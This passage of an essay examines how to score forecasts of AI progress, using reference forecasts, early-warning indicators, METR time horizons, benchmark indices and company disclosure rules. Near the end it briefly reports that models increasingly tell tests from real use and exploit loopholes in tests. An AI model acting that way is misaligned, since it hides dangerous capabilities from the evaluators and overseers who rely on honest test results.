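Neither score considers what evidence was available. One remedy is to compare each forecast with a *reference forecast*, the one that a simple rule would have made from public information on the same date:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the rule has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the rule has negative skill.

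MATH is a good test because Minerva appeared while the 2022 tournament was running. One question is whether any model would solve at least two-thirds of the MATH problems by the end of June 2023. The answer was yes, since Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* records a best score of 69.6%.

In early June 2022 the best published score was still about 7%. One measurement doesn't show a rate of progress, so a simple rule would have assigned a very small chance, say 2%, to a score of two-thirds.

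By 31 October, when the tournament's forecasters stopped updating, Minerva's score of 50% had been public for four months. The best score had risen by 43 points in 16 months, and extending that rise in a straight line to June 2023 gives 83%. The record could not fall, so the lowest possible result was 50%. If we spread the probability evenly between 50% and 83%, the chance of reaching two-thirds is about one in two.

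Now suppose a forecaster said 20%, which has a Brier score of 0.64:

| Date of forecast | Reference probability | Reference score | Skill of a 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2022 | 2% | 0.96 | +0.33 |
| 31 October 2022 | 50% | 0.25 | −1.56 |

The same forecast deserves credit in June and criticism in October. (The 2% and the even spread are choices made for this example, and other reasonable choices would change the numbers but probably not the signs.)

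The tournament's MATH forecasts were made after Minerva. The experts and superforecasters would both have negative skill relative to any rule that gave the actual outcome more than a 21.4% chance. If a rule had given it 50%, the experts' skill would be −1.5 and the superforecasters' −2.3.

This method doesn't change who did best among people who answered the same question on the same date, because it divides their scores by the same number. *Beyond Brier* (2026) makes a similar criticism of scores that subtract a market price. The reference matters when people answered different questions or at different times, and it shows whether a forecaster added anything to public information.

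It is also safer to average the scores over many questions before dividing. If a rule gives 99% to something that happens and a forecaster gives 90%, both do well, but the forecaster's skill on that question alone is −99.

### Who picks the precursors?

Whoever scores the forecasts has to choose the earlier evidence and a rule for extrapolating from it, and after the event it is easy to choose ones that make forecasters look foolish. For Cybench, a straight line would have worked well. The best score had risen by 17.5 points in the last four months of 2024, and another year at that pace gives 87.5%. That was about 6 points off, while the survey's median was off by 20. If forecasts are scored by the size of the miss, the median's skill relative to the straight line was −2.6. Epoch AI found that some participants who gave reasons had not extrapolated the trend, while others had expected companies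 to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

The same rule is useless for FrontierMath, because a straight line through the scores before and after o3 soon passes 100%. Someone who judged the survey only by Cybench would conclude that people should trust trends more, but would conclude that they should trust them less if FrontierMath were the only benchmark considered.

Forecasters on the Millennium question had conflicting signs to go on. Many of those who gave high probabilities cited DeepMind's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year and a half. One expert cited the Clay Mathematics Institute's president, who said that June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The DeepMind statement now looks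 like the better guide, since OpenAI published its proof only about two months after that year and a half ended. But a rule based on how well car companies had kept to their timetables would have given the statement almost no weight.

Even experts may dismiss something that later looks like an early sign. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude had made an advance on the distribution of prime numbers, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved". Three months later Alpöge released the proof. The magazine may well have been right about the August result, so a reference forecast should not count that result as an obvious warning.

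The best protection against choosing a reference forecast in hindsight is for the question's writer to publish one with the question, along with the rule and data used to produce it. If nobody did, a later judge can apply several simple rules and report the range of results. A forecaster who did worse than all of the rules probably deserves blame, but one who did worse than only the most convenient rule may not.

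### Out-of-date starting points

A reference forecast needs an up-to-date starting figure. Some participants in the AI Digest survey worked from 55% for SWE-bench Verified, because the organisers did not update the figures until several weeks after the survey's release. OpenAI had already announced a score of 71.7% for o3. The median forecast of 88% was 7.1 points above the result. A reference forecast of no change would have been 25.9 points too low starting from 55%, but only 9.2 points too low starting from 71.7%. The median forecast's skill was therefore 0.73 when measured from 55% and 0.23 when measured from 71.7%.

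Part of the revenue error has the same cause. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and by December the three companies' true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have closed around 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual revenue. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

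A small test can also give a misleading baseline for measuring a jump. In the LiveCodeBench Pro case, a reader pointed out that the score was based on 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four best models had solved one problem (7%), but together they had solved three (20%). GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 was still too low, but the jump looks smaller from 20% than from 7%.

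### Four questions or one event

In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave all four AI outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. All four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than expected. If we treat that as one event, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of about three. Multiplying the four ratios would give a factor of about 65, but that assumes the outcomes were independent.

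Questions also take years to settle. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of 111 questions in an earlier AI tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, had clear answers by June 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments about milestones 6 to 24 months away. Such tournaments would produce scores sooner, but ten questions about language models would still not be ten independent tests.

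### Right direction, wrong date

Many forecasters who miss a date say afterwards that they were right about the direction. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly predictions, attributes its misses to "Timing, more than direction". It argues that predictions that are too early should still lose points, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. It counted this as a miss a year later, although the prediction eventually came true.

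Scoring forecasts against a single yes-or-no deadline gives similar scores to someone who was a year early and someone who was 20 years early. It is better to ask for the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year, then average the Brier scores. Suppose one person was certain that AI would win Olympiad gold in 2024, another was certain of 2040, and we score the years from 2023 to 2030. AI won gold in 2025, so the first person is wrong only about 2024 and scores 1/8, or 0.125. The second is wrong about every year from 2025 to 2030 and scores 6/8, or 0.75. Someone who says only that AI will win gold eventually has given no probabilities to score.

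Yearly probabilities also stop forecasters from choosing a deadline that makes them look accurate. In Metaculus' *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, 38 forecasters gave a 10% chance of this happening before October 2024. It did not happen, so they scored an excellent 0.01. Two unreleased models reached gold standard nine months after that deadline, but the score doesn't show whether the forecasters expected that or thought it was decades away.

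### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The 2022 tournament did not help to settle whose views on the dangers of AI to trust, although many people had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100.

So neither the superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks nor their good record in other fields shows whether people with low estimates of the risk are right. The AI Digest survey provides similar evidence on a related dispute. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later.

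However, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence that no connection exists. The 38 questions covered nuclear weapons and climate as well as AI, and many were so easy that they didn't separate good forecasters from average ones. A forecaster could also be right about MATH scores and wrong about whether a much more capable AI would be dangerous, because that depends on how the AI would behave and how people would respond.

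A poor record on benchmarks is still a good reason to discount someone's next benchmark forecast, especially if they did worse than a simple rule that used the same public evidence. For risks by 2100, both camps have to rely mainly on their arguments.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts' log score will be 2.4 and the superforecasters' will be 4.6, where lower is better. That would be good evidence about which group better understood the pace of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about which group was right about its dangers.

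## Which early-warning indicators the record supports

A reference forecast can be no better than the public signs it relies on, so people need to choose which signs to watch before they know the outcome. For AI, this idea largely goes back to Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They proposed asking experts which milestones lead to an important outcome, then mapping them with an arrow from each milestone to those that depend on it. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a "canary", because reaching it would bring many others closer.

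Choosing warning signs in advance limits hindsight bias. But the map used to choose them depends on the experts' theory, and experts had the wrong theory about superconductors in 1986 and computer vision around 2012. Most of the early-warning systems organisations have built since 2021 rely less on theory and more on measuring models directly.

### Hits, false alarms and lead time

An indicator's *hit rate* is the share of jumps that it fires before, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases without a jump in which it fires. The probability of a jump once the indicator has fired depends on both rates and on how common jumps are.

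Suppose 10% of striking demonstrations lead to a jump within two years, and an indicator fires for 80% of those and 30% of the rest. Out of 100 demonstrations:

| | Jump within two years | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator fires | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Indicator stays silent | 2 | 63 | 65 |

Only 8 of the 35 alarms (about 23%) are right. The indicator is still useful, because a jump is more than twice as likely as usual after an alarm, and the chance falls to 3% without one. Whether 23% is high enough to act on depends on how disruptive the response would be. A bank could sensibly install security updates at those odds, but a government would want better odds before closing a research programme.

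Adding a second indicator with the same error rates helps if the two are independent. Both would then fire before 6.4 of the 10 jumps and in 8.1 of the other 90 cases, so a double alarm would be right 44% of the time. However, requiring both to fire would miss more than a third of jumps. AI indicators are also rarely independent, because one strong new model can raise benchmark scores and revenue together.

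To count hits and false alarms later, forecasters have to write down the trigger, the expected jump and a deadline. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests some concrete triggers, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own. It sensibly intends them to prompt planners to revise their assumptions, but nobody could score them as warnings without an expected jump and a deadline.

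### Five indicators against the cases

| Indicator | A useful warning | A clear failure |
|---|---|---|
| First scores above chance on a hard test | Models began to pass AISI's expert hacking tasks in April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview | A vehicle covered 7 miles of DARPA's desert course in 2004, 16 years before the public could hail a driverless car |
| Partial credit in a graded series of tests | Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones two months before another model finished | Go programs gained only half a rank from 2012 to 2014, just before the jump |
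| Paid niche use | Companies were fixing flaws that XBOW reported 10 months before Mythos Preview | Banks used networks to read cheques 16 years before AlexNet |
| Low or falling cost per task | OpenAI's $200 solutions came two months before its 722 manuscripts | Progress in chips alone suggested in 2008 that Go would take another 32 years |
| Sudden rise in effort | DeepMind and Facebook had both published work on Go by late 2015 | Ford, Lyft and Uber all invested in driverless cars, then sold or stopped funding their projects |

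The middle column was easier to fill in because we already know which jumps happened. We therefore can't use these cases to replace the example's 80% and 30% with real values, and any hit rate calculated from them is probably too high.

The first scores above chance on a test seem to be the best sign that models will soon do well on the rest of it. The best score on MATH rose from 7% to 50% in 16 months, and the best on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25% in six weeks. New tests may also look harder than they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest of 38 benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have yet scored well on them. But a good test score doesn't show when people will be able to use the capability, as the desert race demonstrated.

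Paid use is better evidence about adoption, but growth in total revenue can mislead because it can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 when he wrote. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If both rates stay constant, the two companies' combined revenue grows about fourfold a year while Anthropic has a tenth of it, and nearly sevenfold once Anthropic has half.

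Cost per task is better for predicting how large a jump will be than when it will happen, because it doesn't show when a company will decide to spend the money.

A rise in effort was a useful warning sign for Go but a misleading one for cars. It could also fail to show a speed-up that has other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that researchers who examined Anthropic's internal data were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration, so an outsider who tracked only computing power would have missed it.

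### When a graded test runs out of hard tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs the most closely watched graded series. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's *time horizon*. In a January revision, METR (2026) estimated that the longest time horizon had doubled about every six and a half months since 2019.

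METR's time-horizon series gave good warning until models could do nearly all of its tasks. In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain since January could have been anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold. The interval was this wide because METR had too few tasks that the model failed.

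The growth rate is more reliable than any single score. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift individual time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, a bias that remains untested.

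Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how hard the tasks were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models improving at a constant rate would seem to speed up as their horizons approached 30 minutes and slow down afterwards.

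In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Combining many benchmarks into one index

An aggregate index avoids some of this trouble by moving from old benchmarks to new ones as models outgrow them. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index, gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

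score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point. The paper estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%.

A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce the 1,324 known scores from 179 models. Two models can be compared even if they were never scored on the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The calculation doesn't use the models' dates, yet the best capability rose in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

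The researchers then tested whether such an index could detect a sudden acceleration. They generated artificial histories in which the pace of progress doubled, fitted two straight lines to each, and raised an alarm if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first. With a realistic amount of noise, the alarm came within two to three months of the change. The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of histories generated with no acceleration, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the history.

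This makes it the only indicator here with a measured error rate, although the data were artificial. Suppose the pace of progress doubles in one period out of ten and the method catches every case. Over 100 periods it would give 10 correct alarms and 34 false ones, so an alarm would again be right only about 23% of the time. The paper sensibly recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

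On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. Progress after the break was 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the factor of two that the researchers required for an alarm. The clearest acceleration in the data would therefore not have triggered an alarm. A threshold of 1.9 would have caught it but also caused more false alarms. The researchers found the break using data up to late 2025, so the result doesn't show how early anyone could have detected it.

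A single index can also hide a jump in one field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall, only two points above Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software. The mathematics score would have been a better early indicator of the mathematical results of autumn 2026 than the overall score.

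### A slowdown that has not arrived

An indicator can also falsely signal a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) challenged METR's exponential trend by fitting an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025.

The paper does not state a ceiling, but its method implies one, because this kind of curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point. The best models around that date were o3, with a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, with 1 hour 50 minutes, according to METR figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Doubling those gives a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Before the paper appeared, Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had reached about five hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus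 4.6 was above the implied ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex model that treats ordinary language ability and reasoning as two technologies, each with its own S-curve, and multiplies the two curves. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. In its November update, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That counts against the forecast, although the update came only four and a half months after the predicted flattening and METR had changed its tasks.

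The paper's more general argument has held up better. Its model shows that several technologies, each of which levels off, can together look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. The early part of an S-curve also looks almost exactly like an exponential, so data from before the bend are little help in locating it. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts were, not to make one, and their own curve proved fragile too.

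Progress may still be much slower on work that is hard to check. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's update, but METR's staff thought none of them were useful. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

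*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest version of this case, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in how the companies and METR define a task may explain some of the gap. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at METR's long-run rate, so the choice of measure could matter more than anything else in a forecast of when AI will do a given job.

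### Scanning papers with AI

Many of the precursors in these cases were papers that few people outside a specialty had read. Language models can read papers from every specialty, which might help them spot the next precursor. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models about results that appeared after the models' training data ended.

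Given four possible research routes to an advance, GPT-5.4, the best model, picked the right one 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time. No model beat 53%, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method without being given options, its proposals were detailed and plausible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the method that worked.

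The models' predicted dates were also too late, by an average of nearly 10 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 for the older GPT-4o. Part of this error comes from the test's design, which included only advances published by March 2026. A forecaster who gave reasonable weight to later dates would therefore look too pessimistic, much as studies of successful inventions make the usual lag look too short. LLaMA 3.3 was the worst model at picking routes but the best at predicting dates, so a good date score may reflect a habit of guessing near dates more than an understanding of science.

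The result on whether advances happen is harder to dismiss. An indicator that fires equally often whether or not an advance follows has no value. In terms of the earlier example, if 10% of demonstrations lead to a jump, 10% of its alarms will be right. Letting the models search for information from before their cut-off dates helped but did not close the gap.

An automated scan might well have picked out the December 2014 Go papers and described how to combine a network with tree search. On this evidence, it could not have predicted whether the combination would beat Lee Sedol in two years or ten. Such scans are therefore better suited to listing things to measure than to issuing warnings. The newest models of late 2026 may do better, since the strongest model tested had training data ending in August 2025.

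### When the strongest models are unreleased

All these indicators give late warnings if they use only public models. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

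The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also guessed, with much less confidence, that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

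Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change of pace, and that the internal models rule this out. The internal models probably do strengthen the case for a change of pace. But by his own account, the newest ones raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is small compared with the uncertainty.

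The assessment surprised people who follow the public indicators closely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that Anthropic was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. All of them now expected AI to be able to replace a leading company's human researchers at some point in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given AI a 50% chance of reaching that ability before 2029.

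There had been public hints. In July, Kwa (2026) analysed Anthropic's disclosure that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He found that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. His estimate holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with it. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before METR's assessment.

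### What companies, testers and laws disclose

Anthropic has promised to watch for the point at which AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026) describes this policy threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In early November, the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

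In August, Anthropic's public risk report estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and treated a speed-up above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the twofold threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. This judgment became public on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

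A yes-or-no threshold works badly here because an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show which side of 2 the true figure is on, and a company has commercial and political reasons to report the lower side. If companies regularly reported an estimate with its interval, outsiders would learn more and could choose their own threshold. The estimate would also need good evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

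Outside testers can see a model before the public does, but they often cannot publish their findings until the company releases the model. METR (2026) reached its conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, but they did not appear until 9 November. One was that the model was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks that are easy to check. About three months after OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale, Britain's AISI announced that the model could take over the institute's hardest network.

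A high score in these tests is also stronger evidence than a low one. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. A tester may also have given the model too little time or poor instructions, as AISI conceded about GPT-5.6 Sol.

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they manage such risks, mostly voluntarily. California and New York have since made some disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting such incidents.

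The California law partly covers unreleased models by requiring developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in using models internally. But those summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so officials may get a warning that outside forecasters do not. Neither law requires a company to announce that an unreleased model has become much more capable. Anthropic could lawfully have kept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis private indefinitely, because such a proof is not a safety incident.
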